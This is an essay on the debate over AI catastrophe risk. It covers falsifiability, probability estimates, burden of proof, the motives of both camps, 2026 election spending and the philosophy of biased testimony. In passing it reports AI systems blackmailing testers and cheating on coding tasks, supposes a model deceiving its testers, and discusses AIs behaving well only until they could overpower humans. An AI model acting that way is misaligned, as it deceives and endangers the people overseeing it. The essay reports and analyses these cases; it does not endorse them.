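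Many of the papers measured AI against humans, often by its success at games and tests, and treated success at a narrow task as a sign of general ability. A considerable share described dangerous AI in terms of consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and tended to assume that machines would acquire these qualities. Numerical forecasts were very common. One paper gave a 5% chance of human-level AI within a few years, and another speculated that building AI agents out of language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesses look precise. They also found that almost no paper discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics.

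That last omission is the most damaging, because a forecast of runaway progress depends on its assumptions about hardware and money. One exception in the sample is the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that progress will run into physical limits and that claims of an intelligence explosion require "extraordinary evidence". The assumption about consciousness matters less than the review implies. A machine could pursue a harmful goal competently without feeling anything, so a paper that predicts conscious machines makes an assumption it doesn't need.

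The review describes its findings with words like "many" and "considerable" instead of counting papers. It includes nothing published after September 2024, so it does not cover the AI systems of the past two years. It leaves out blogs and books, which Bareis and colleagues themselves say dominate the debate, but includes some eccentric papers, such as one proposing humanoid robots as humanity's "heirs". It is fair to criticize a weak journal literature, but the best arguments for the risk may be elsewhere.

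Arguments outside academic papers also rest on unstated assumptions. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse arguments about AI from interviews on a popular podcast, and judged that 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left value judgements unstated 42.5% of the time, more often than any other kind of premise.

Bareis and colleagues also mistake Andreessen for a supporter of the "AI X-risk agenda", which they say he has helped to move to the centre of US policymaking. He is one of its most vocal critics. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) calls the idea that AI will decide to kill us a superstition and argues that developing the technology is a moral obligation.

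### "What would falsify the hypothesis?"

Andreessen complains that the fear of AI catastrophe is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it and how we would know we were approaching a danger zone. He says these questions mostly go unanswered, apart from the retort that he can't prove a catastrophe won't happen. If that were the only retort, he would be right to dismiss it, since people could say the same about almost any imaginable disaster.

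Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, make the complaint more carefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, so that people can test it, and they agree that demanding an example of a murderous superintelligence would be unreasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that present training methods give AIs strange preferences that only partly overlap with ours, and that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence to the contrary because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. She might be planning to poison everyone, but that isn't a plausible explanation without specific evidence.

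The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because we trust the colleague from long experience of people who share food, including many who could have poisoned somebody and got away with it, but we have no experience of machines that could overpower humanity and chose not to. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise this gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to win a conflict with us, and "after", when it would win. Good behaviour before might not continue after. One online commenter replying to Barnett and colleagues added that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that a sound argument from premises we already accept is also a reason to believe something.

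In Rudner's example of the atomic bomb, the physicists could not safely explode a bomb to find out whether it would set off a runaway reaction. They had to calculate the answer in advance, and it would have been foolish to tell them that their concern was unfalsifiable. But they could calculate with a theory that had already passed many tests on a smaller scale, and Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares have no such theory. So the best reply to the complaint is that people can test the argument's premises even though nobody can safely test its conclusion. For example, they can study whether training produces goals that developers did not intend, or whether AI's abilities grow in sudden jumps. Barnett and colleagues expect no sharp gap between "before" and "after". They point out that Microsoft is already hard to shut down yet cannot take over the world, and they expect AI to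 spend a long time in that middle range, where people can notice and correct problems. If they are right, the "before and after" argument is much weaker.

People who use this reply and count bad behaviour by AIs as support for the theory would have to count its absence against the theory. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of such behaviour, including blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks, and write that these look just like what their theory predicts. Suppose a reader gives the theory a 50% chance, and thinks such behaviour is 90% likely if the theory is true and 60% likely if it is false. Seeing the behaviour should raise her estimate to 60%, and not seeing it should have lowered it to 20%. Her belief is falsifiable in the ordinary way if she would have accepted that drop, but she can't count the blackmail as support if she would have said instead that the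 AIs were hiding their real goals.

Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of roughly this fault. They say the pair did not foresee how easy it would be to make present-day language models friendly, and have since maintained that their theory fit the new evidence all along. This is the most serious part of the complaint because it concerns how particular people treated evidence. Barnett and colleagues also object that blackmail and cheating are human failings rather than alien ones. This objection is weaker because, as another reader remarked, a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness could be disastrous too.

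A person's values can stop evidence from changing their *policy* even when it could change their theory. In the malaria example, someone who counted 10¹⁶ future lives would prefer AI safety to nets as long as the chance of extinction was at least one in 50 million. No foreseeable research could show that the risk is lower than that. A sceptic would be right that nothing would change this person's mind, but the reason is the number of future lives the person counts, not a defect in their theory of AI.

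### What one probability leaves out

The threshold formula needs a single value of *p*. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that a single value conceals how little anyone knows. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. As many as four sides could have stars, and he calls this 4/6 the Plausibility. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But you would give the same answer if you had seen all six sides and two had stars, although you would then know far more.

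Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence against it is, and how much remains unknown, so that the three shares add up to 100%. To get a probability, he divides the share for catastrophe by the shares for and against it combined. He applies this to a concerned group at 25% and a sceptical group at 0.1%, figures close to those in Rosenberg and Karger's study, and shows that the two groups could have exactly the same evidence for catastrophe:

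| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Unknown | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |

On these numbers the groups would disagree only about how much reason there is to expect things to go well. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility and thinks that the real groups probably also differed about the evidence for catastrophe. (The groups also differed in how far they trusted arguments with many steps.)

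Lohn's method also has problems. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, their combined Belief could be anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on whether the remainder represents ignorance or confidence that catastrophe won't happen, and on the analyst's rule for combining them. Lohn admits that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable, and that they have had more practice with probabilities. But his two extra questions are easy to ask, and the answers would show whether a high estimate comes from strong evidence of danger or from a lack of evidence of safety.

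### Who has to prove what

The first minister, who would ban larger models at anything above 0.1%, must still choose a standard of proof if she receives Lohn's table instead of a single probability. If she acts only on positive evidence of danger, the relevant figure is 0.05% for both groups, and she does nothing. If she acts unless someone has ruled the danger out, the relevant figure is the Plausibility, about 50% for the sceptical group and nearly 100% for the concerned one, and she imposes the ban. Neither group's forecast determines which standard she should use. Jeffrey thought that a rule of preparing for the worst case was too pessimistic as a general policy but right in some circumstances, though he added that nobody had explained which ones.

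People usually decide who bears the burden of proof by appealing to one of two principles. The first requires anyone who exposes others to a risk to show that it is acceptable, as drug companies must before they sell a drug. The second requires anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom to show that the restriction is necessary. Andreessen relies on the second when he objects that a precautionary stance on AI might require "large amounts of physical violence and death". Both principles are respectable, and both apply to AI, because building it may endanger people who never agreed to the risk and banning it would take a lot of coercion.

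Much of the dispute over "no evidence" is nevertheless factual. Research can help establish whether training gives AI systems unintended goals, whether their abilities grow suddenly, whether shortages of chips or power will hold them back, and what would be lost in a pause. Sceptics are making a claim about the world if they mean that the answers to these questions make catastrophe very unlikely. But a sceptic who means that nobody should slow AI down until someone proves the danger is taking a position on who should bear the burden of proof. So is a concerned person who wants companies to stop until they prove that their systems are safe.

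Bareis and colleagues conflate these claims. They write that nobody can prove or disprove future AI catastrophes, and conclude that policymakers need not give them priority. But nobody can prove or disprove that AI will stay under control either. Their conclusion follows only if the burden of proof falls on those who warn of danger, and a review of hidden assumptions in 81 papers can't establish that it does.

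## The same charge against low estimates

People concerned about AI risk often attribute low estimates of it to values or interests, and they say this about several quite different groups. For example, someone who wants AI left alone until someone proves that it is dangerous may have a strict view about the burden of proof, and may also own shares in an AI company.

Some of the alleged motives could lower someone's estimate of how likely AI is to become extremely powerful or of how dangerous it would then be, while others could make a catastrophe seem less bad.

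| Group | Alleged interest or value | What it would lower |
|---|---|---|
| Builders and investors | Money and status | The chance that powerful AI causes a catastrophe |
| Some accelerationists | Moral concern for AIs | How bad human loss of control would be |
| Critics of corporate power | Distrust of AI companies | The chance that AI becomes extremely powerful |
| Academics and artists | Threatened work and status | The chance that AI becomes extremely powerful |

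An investor might think powerful AI is 90% likely and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is built, while a critic of the industry might put those figures at 5% and 18%. Both would report a 0.9% risk of catastrophe, even though they disagree widely on both figures.

### Builders and investors

If AI is dangerous enough to need strict regulation, the people who build it and invest in it could lose a lot of money. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, examined such people's writing for excessive trust in technology's power to solve complex social problems. He listed 19 people with direct power over AI, mostly heads of leading companies and partners in venture capital firms, and analysed two texts by each of the seven who had written most substantially about technology and society.

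In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer mentioned risks and then managed, justified or resolved the concern, often by proposing more technology. The exception was Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which acknowledges no risks. Andreessen writes that "our enemy is the Precautionary Principle" and that more technology can solve any material problem.

The scoring makes this result hard to interpret. Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences, added points for those that support the doctrine, subtracted points for those that oppose it, and adjusted for length. A sentence that proposes a technical fix for a risk adds two points, and one that argues against a concern adds one, regardless of the argument's quality. So an executive who gave an excellent reason to think AI is safe would look more ideological for it, as would a safety researcher who proposed a better way to catch AI models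 deceiving people.

The seven writers aren't all sceptics either. They include Amodei, whose 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were among the texts most opposed to the doctrine. If people who warn about AI and people who dismiss the warnings both mention a risk and then offer a solution, that habit can't explain why anyone's estimate is low. Pérez-Urbina cautions that his scores do not measure beliefs.

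The changes over time are better evidence. In 2020 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, wrote an article on why AI needs regulation that leaned slightly against the doctrine. By 2025 he was writing that policy should not hold back innovation, and his score had risen sharply. Scores rose for five of the seven writers while investment in AI grew rapidly, as we would expect if commercial interest shaped what they wrote. But two texts per writer is very little evidence, the audiences differed, and AI had improved so much that an honest observer might also have become more excited about it.

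Matthew Barnett, one of the three founders of Mechanize who criticised Yudkowsky and Soares, has answered the accusation in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He accepts that it is more plausible of him than of Yudkowsky, because he stands to make far more money. But he says he formed his main views before he could profit from them, and points to hundreds of comments and posts from 2023 onwards in which he doubted the arguments for AI risk. He adds that if he were only after money, he could have kept quiet or started a company with a safety brand. He also expects AI to transform the economy as the Industrial Revolution did, but not until around 2045, which a founder would be unlikely to say if he were just promoting his product.

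Alexander used the same defence for company leaders who warn of catastrophe, and it works equally well for Barnett. If Barnett's dates are right, he did not form his opinion because of money. But founders select themselves, just as safety researchers do, so founders' average estimate could still be too low.

### Accelerationists who would share the future with AIs

Barnett also openly holds values that make it less bad for humans to lose control. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless, from an impartial moral perspective". He expects even AIs with goals of their own to be conscious and to share many human concepts. He would therefore bring them into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as he would with human children who didn't share his exact values. Elsewhere he compares people who fear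 replacement by AI to hunter-gatherers who might have seen farming as a threat to everything that mattered.

One reader objected that Barnett sometimes seemed to imply that extinction would be fine if our replacements were happier, though the reader doubted that he meant it. Barnett replied, in the comments under his post *A reflection on the posts I have written*, that the death of every human would be a "devastating tragedy". He argues that if AIs carried on a flourishing civilisation, the world would lose eight billion lives but not all the value of the future.

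This makes a large difference to policy. Barnett estimates that delaying medical breakthroughs by ten years could contribute to the early deaths of around a billion people. Suppose a ten-year pause would cause that many early deaths and remove the whole risk of extinction. If a precaution is worthwhile when *p* > *C* / *L*, someone who counts only the eight billion people alive today should support the pause if the risk is above 12.5%. Someone who thinks extinction would also destroy 10¹⁶ future lives should support it if the risk is above one in ten million. A person with Barnett's values could therefore agree with the concerned donor that the risk is 10% and still oppose the pause.

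She would have to accept his figure of a billion deaths, though, which seems high. About 60 million people die each year, so even if AI prevented every death for ten years, it would save about 600 million people. With that figure, the threshold falls to 7.5%, and she should support the pause after all.

Moral concern for AIs doesn't generally make people less worried about AI risk. Another participant in the same discussion cited a survey that asked effective altruists whether most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings. About 22% agreed and 47% disagreed, but among those who called AI risk a top priority, 37% agreed and 30% disagreed. People who care about digital minds may fear that an AI takeover would produce miserable ones, or none.

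The charge of ideology is therefore partly correct about accelerationists like Barnett, whose opposition to a pause depends heavily on their values. But that is a disagreement about the stakes, and he has disclosed it. His values don't explain why he thinks extinction is unlikely. His forecasts may even influence his values, since one of his reasons for welcoming AIs is that he expects them to resemble us.

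### Critics of the industry, academics and artists

People who distrust AI companies have a reason to doubt what those companies say about their products. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) points out that SpaceX's pitch to investors in June relied heavily on the claim that the industry will soon build AGI or something beyond it. She calls this claim speculative hype and the beliefs behind it cult-like.

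A company that is raising money is a poor witness to its own prospects, but that is only a reason to ignore its word and look for other evidence, not to believe the opposite. Maréchal also makes the forecast too easy to dismiss when she describes the expected machines as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent, since a machine could be dangerous without being any of these. Distrust of the companies doesn't reliably lead to low estimates either. Torres distrusts them as much as anyone does, and expects their technology to end humanity.

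A 2026 essay by Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, faculty and students at Boston University, argues that academics and artists have a more personal motive, because AI threatens the value of their skills and therefore their income and status. The essay cites the psychologist Paul Bloom, who says that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. Kumar and colleagues think this motive leads many critics to accept weak arguments that AI is useless, ruinous for the environment or built on theft.

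Their best evidence is that some critics seem to have changed their principles. Intellectuals used to defend file sharing, fan fiction and the pirate library Sci-Hub against strict copyright, but many now call it theft when a company trains AI on published work. Kumar and colleagues also find the environmental objection out of proportion. They estimate that a year of heavy chatbot use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for the average American. They add that data centres had existed for decades, but the objection took off only once people disliked AI for other reasons.

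There are innocent explanations for both changes. Someone can consistently forgive a student who downloads an article and object to a company that builds a trillion-dollar product out of millions of them. Environmentalists had good reason to pay more attention once data centres' demand for electricity began to climb, and Kumar and colleagues themselves report projections that AI's environmental toll will double or triple within five years. Academics can also say that they know the institutions AI may damage. The essay grants this, and says that a motive for making an argument doesn't refute it.

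None of this is about catastrophe, though. Kumar and colleagues list human extinction among the better arguments against AI. Someone who wants to condemn AI could call it useless or deadly, and "deadly" is the harsher verdict. A novelist who feels threatened by AI will give a low estimate of the risk only if she has decided AI is useless, perhaps because she last tried a chatbot three years ago. Kumar and colleagues say many critics know only models several years out of date, which is ignorance rather than ideology.

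### Sceptics with no obvious stake

Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range predictions. As a group they don't own AI companies, campaign against them or lose commissions to image generators, yet they have given low estimates of AI risk. Sceptics can therefore use Alexander's argument about independent experts to show that low estimates aren't just an excuse made by investors.

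Superforecasters may have other biases. Those who built their reputations by expecting the next year to look much like the last may do the same on a question where that assumption fails. But this is a criticism of their method, and settling it requires evidence about AI rather than about the forecasters' finances.

When someone dismisses people concerned about AI risk because of their outlook, it is fair to reply that investors have at least as clear a motive for low estimates. But this reply gives nobody a reason to raise their estimate of the risk. Ignoring everything Andreessen has said about AI would not change the evidence about whether people can control it.

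### Money in the 2026 midterms

Both camps spent heavily on the US midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections), started with more than $100 million from Andreessen's firm, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), the super PAC's network believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should override the states' laws.

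Opponents accused the PAC's backers of greed. QuitGPT's campaign page *Bleeding the Future* said that the PAC's main goal is to "destroy AI regulation by any means" and that its backers want to "rig the laws toward a Big Tech agenda". Two months before the vote, Michael had attacked the "deep-rooted ideology" of AI safety, in effect accusing its supporters of fanaticism.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him in the primary. He lost in June and said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

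These sums are weak evidence of whose estimate is better, because an investor who sincerely thought AI safe would give money to fight regulation, and so would one who only wanted to protect his shares. By Gage's count, safety and populist PACs had spent $44.4 million by 6 November, and their opponents had spent $27.9 million. Anyone who treats spending as a sign of bad faith should therefore be at least as suspicious of the people who warn about AI.

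QuitGPT alleges that Leading the Future's donors have tried to secure legal immunity in case their AI kills hundreds or thousands of people. If true, this would be more informative than QuitGPT's other accusations. A company that is sure no such disaster will happen has little use for immunity, so one that lobbied hard for it might privately think the risk is higher than it admits. It could still reply that it feared lawsuits over disasters it hadn't caused.

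### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The complaint suits people with very different interests. Swoboda and colleagues find versions of it in Gebru's criticism of AI companies and in remarks by Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who said that current problems deserve our full attention.

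Researchers can test this accusation, unlike most accusations about motive, because it implies a prediction. Swoboda and colleagues break it into four supposed effects of talking about existential risk: such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, leads companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. They ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

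Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the argument. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually while playing down the risks, so their prominence in the AI debate needs no special explanation. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller ones. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about present harms might prioritize removing biased or toxic material from training data, which might do nothing to prevent a takeover.

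These examples show that present harms still received attention, but not how much they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Researchers can make that comparison with an experiment, at least for public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

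The headlines about extinction did make people take existential risk more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Hoes and Gilardi measured each effect once in the first or second study and again in the third:

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First measurement | Third study |
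|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall in perceived impact fits the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it didn't reappear in the third study, which was larger. The first +0.18 was the only increase that remained significant after this correction. In every group, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

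This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about deepfakes. But participants could rate both dangers higher without choosing between them, whereas a legislature with limited time or a newspaper with one front page has to choose. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

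Some people concerned about AI risk have overstated the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes from it that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich news release, saying only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of attention to present problems.

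Campaigners who fear extinction may have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), two of whom work at the advocacy group Seismic Foundation, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. Their evidence, including tests of actual campaign messages, suggests that people become more worried when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, a campaign that ignored present harms would give up its most persuasive material.

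The distraction argument is more plausible for research jobs and grants, which are limited. Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers, in which safety overtook ethics, doesn't show displacement, because safety could have grown faster without ethics losing any researchers. Showing displacement would require finding researchers who went into safety but would otherwise have studied present harms, or funders who cut ethics funding to pay for safety.

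## When the origin of a belief is a reason to doubt it

Critics of each camp attribute its estimates of AI risk to its surroundings or interests. Even if they are right about both camps, that doesn't establish how dangerous AI is. Philosophers call rejecting a claim just because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. Someone making a debunking argument concludes only that a belief is unjustified because of how a person came to hold it, and an unjustified belief can still be true.

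### Bulverism

C. S. Lewis thought that his contemporaries constantly committed a version of this fallacy in which they assumed that an opponent was wrong and explained what had led him to his belief, without refuting it. In a 1941 essay, excerpted by the website Futility Closet (2023), he called this Bulverism after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. When Bulver was five, he heard his father make a claim about triangles and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he never needed to refute anyone.

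Lewis wanted people to check whether a belief is wrong before explaining why someone holds it. Suppose a man believes, after doing his accounts, that he has a large bank balance. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, you have to check the sum yourself rather than study his wishes. His psychology becomes relevant only if you find a mistake.

A sceptical essay on a forum for effective altruists, *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, asks why so many intelligent people would "coalesce around an unreasonable position" and suggests a general foreboding about the future, coupled with motivated reasoning. That would be Bulverism if the essay had started there. But it first argues that forecasts should begin from base rates, which for human extinction caused by technology means zero. So it keeps to Lewis's order, although its psychology is then only as good as the argument about base rates.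 (That argument has a weakness, since any species still around to keep records will find that it has never gone extinct.)

Lewis's example is a little too convenient, because anybody can check a sum. A minister deciding what to do about AI can't check most of the relevant research, and neither can most experts outside their own speciality. Someone who couldn't see the man's accounts would do well to find out whether he had overestimated his balance every month for the past ten years.

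### Causes that should worry us

Some causes of a belief also justify it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of thinking that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that the baby is named Owen. The memory causes the belief and is good evidence for it. Similarly, a critic who says that someone fears AI only because she saw what ChatGPT could do may have described a cause that also justifies her fear.

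Other causes have no bearing on whether the belief is true. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that depend on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction and was disturbed that he apparently did so because he had gone to Oxford.

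The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have told Cohen not to worry. If Cohen has good reasons for his belief, he can count himself lucky that his education led him to them. Vavova thinks this answer is too easy, and imagines an experiment to show why. You read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that they used subliminal images to push half of the participants towards that conclusion, but can't disclose which half you were in. It would be absurd to answer that pet therapy does work, so you must have been in the lucky half. You have learned that there is a 50% chance that the images warped your judgement, and you can't use that same judgement to rule this out.

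But every belief has some irrelevant cause, and if that were enough to undermine a belief, we would have to give up nearly all of them. Vavova therefore proposes a narrower rule. You should revise a belief to the extent that you have good reason to think you are mistaken, and that reason must not depend on the belief or your arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule that would make you revise unless you could independently show that you are reliable. White had warned that such a requirement leads to a very general scepticism, since nobody can set aside all of their own reasoning at once.

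Under Vavova's rule, the mere possibility of bias is no reason to revise a belief until someone produces evidence that the bias is likely. This applies to both effective altruists and venture capitalists, who might each be biased about AI.

White also suspected that people like Cohen are really bothered by disagreement, since other intelligent philosophers reached the opposite view from the same evidence. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but there would still be plenty to worry about. So a group can't dispel suspicion of a shared bias by pointing out that all its members agree.

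A safety researcher may think she would have been a sceptic if she had joined a group of competitive forecasters instead. If she regards the two groups as equally good at finding the truth, she is in Cohen's position, and Vavova thinks that Cohen should lose some confidence. She can keep her confidence if she has a separate reason to trust her own group, for instance that its members know more about how companies train AI. A forecaster might say that his group has a better record of prediction. Both reasons are acceptable because neither assumes an answer to the question of how dangerous AI is. Neither the researcher nor the forecaster may argue that the other group must be unreliable because it is wrong about AI.

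Vavova gives no formula for how far to revise, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose the researcher and the forecaster would both have put the risk at 2% before hearing any arguments. She now puts it at 20%, and he puts it at 0.1%. Each accepts a 50% chance that the people around them have distorted their judgment of the arguments so badly that they should return to 2%. Averaging the two possibilities gives 11% for her and about 1% for him, so her estimate nearly halves while his rises tenfold. A person needs to be almost certain that his reasoning is sound to hold a probability very close to zero, so admitting that it may not be can raise his estimate many times over.

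This shrinks the gap between them from 200-fold to about tenfold. But if they count only people now alive, neither would change what they do with the grant in the malaria example, because they are still on opposite sides of the 2.5% threshold.

In practice the evidence is often too vague even for this. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi describes "gray cases", in which learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that it can still give a person a practical reason to investigate further. Most of what critics have found about either camp, such as who funds it and who belongs to it, probably falls in this category.

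### What a biased witness is worth

People who can't check the research themselves have to decide how much to trust those who can. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to do this. Suppose you put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and somebody then tells you that it will. Nobody can observe yet whether she is right. But if a catastrophe is coming there may be early signs of it, and an informed person might have noticed them. What matters is how much more likely she is to say it if it is true:

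new odds = old odds × (chance she says it if true / chance she says it if false)

A committed believer might have a 90% chance of warning you if a catastrophe is coming and an 80% chance if it isn't. The ratio of those chances is 1.125, so her warning would raise a 5% estimate of the risk to about 5.6%. An independent observer might have a 60% chance of warning you if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. That ratio is 3, so the observer's warning would raise the same estimate to about 13.6%. The believer is less likely to miss a real catastrophe, but her warning is weak evidence because she would probably have given it anyway.

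The same rule works for people who say that AI is safe. Suppose an investor is the believer's mirror image, with a 0.9 chance of denying the danger if there is none and a 0.8 chance of denying it if there is. If each speaker must either predict a catastrophe or deny that one is coming, your 5% changes as follows:

| Speaker | Predicts a catastrophe | Denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Committed believer | 5.6% | 2.6% |
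| Independent observer | 13.6% | 2.6% |
| Committed investor | 9.5% | 4.5% |

The investor's reassurance and the believer's warning are about equally weak evidence, but either person provides much stronger evidence by saying something unexpected. On these numbers, a believer who says the danger is unreal should change your view exactly as much as an independent observer who says so. This is a reason to give some weight to Yudkowsky's change of mind, since he originally wanted to hasten the singularity. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher who left her job because she no longer believed in the danger would deserve more attention than an investor who never believed in it.

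Even if a critic proved that a researcher would have predicted catastrophe whatever the facts, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and your estimate would stay at 5%. You should lower it only if you had already given her prediction too much weight. For example, someone who thought she was an independent observer and raised their estimate to 13.6% should lower it to 5.6% on learning of her commitment.

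The combined testimony of a biased group can still be useful evidence. If ten committed believers had reached their views separately, together they would move your estimate to 14.6%, slightly further than one independent observer would.

All of this depends on the figure of 0.8, the believer's chance of warning you about a catastrophe that isn't coming. A critic who calls her an ideologue is in effect claiming to know that this figure is high, and needs evidence for it. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks what evidence would be good enough. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which you are at a school music contest and feel sure that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You may discount his opinion because parents are generally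 poor judges of their own children's playing, but not because you are certain that Kirsten was better, since that would let you dismiss anyone who disagreed with you.

Ballantyne adds that the father might also be a professional contest judge, specially trained to avoid favouritism. So before you discount someone's opinion, you should know that the suspected factor usually biases people and that it applies to this person, and you should have looked carefully for anything that might counteract it. If the factor also applies to you, the argument discredits your own opinion too. An executive who says that AI safety researchers' salaries depend on AI being dangerous has this problem if his own salary depends on it being safe.

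Psychologists have found that we see bias more readily in others than in ourselves, partly because we judge others by their behaviour and ourselves by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal bias. Self-flattery makes this worse. Ballantyne cites a study in which 94% of college teachers rated their own work as above average. He compares us to a pilot at high altitude whose reasoning may deteriorate from lack of oxygen while still seeming good to her, and who needs an instrument to detect the problem. A founder or safety researcher who looks inward and finds only a love of truth therefore has very little evidence that he is unbiased.

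### Testimony and argument

Proof that a speaker is biased is a reason to trust her testimony less, but it doesn't weaken an argument that other people can check. If a committed believer in AI risk reports that an AI model deceived its testers, and sceptics rerun the test and get the same result, her motives no longer matter. An investor's motives are equally irrelevant if he uses public figures to show that a chip shortage will slow AI down.

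An estimate of catastrophe usually contains steps that nobody can check in this way. Suppose a forecaster thinks that five things must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and gives each a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these gives about 3%. Somebody who leans slightly towards alarm might put each step at 60%, which gives 8%, and somebody who leans the other way might put each at 40%, which gives 1%. The totals differ almost eightfold, even though each judgement looks reasonable on its own and a reader checking the argument line by line would find no mistake.

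A reader who accepts such an argument is trusting the forecaster's judgment on five numbers, so the forecaster's bias matters much as it would if she had stated only the total. The charge of ideology is therefore more relevant to a published probability of doom than to an experiment or a proof, and it applies equally to low estimates, such as 0.1%.

Bias can also affect which arguments reach the reader. Ballantyne notes in a footnote that a wise juror knows a lawyer will call only the experts who help her side, and may discount their testimony without suspecting any of them of bias. Similarly, a reader could check every item in a list of AI systems that blackmailed or cheated, find them all accurate, and still not know how many systems behaved well in the same tests. Someone who reads only an investor's list of diseases that AI may cure has the same problem. Readers might find the missing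 information in what the list author's opponents have collected, but they won't get it by doubting the author.

### Explanations that are too easy to vary

The forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* shows how quickly accusations of bias can cancel each other out. It was about a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run. Superforecasters in the tournament gave much lower estimates of extinction from AI than specialists did. One participant in the discussion said that AI safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the danger. Another was baffled by this and thought that AI safety wouldn't make a list of the thousand best careers for getting rich and famous. Someone replied that safety workers' jobs and standing depend entirely on the risk being high.

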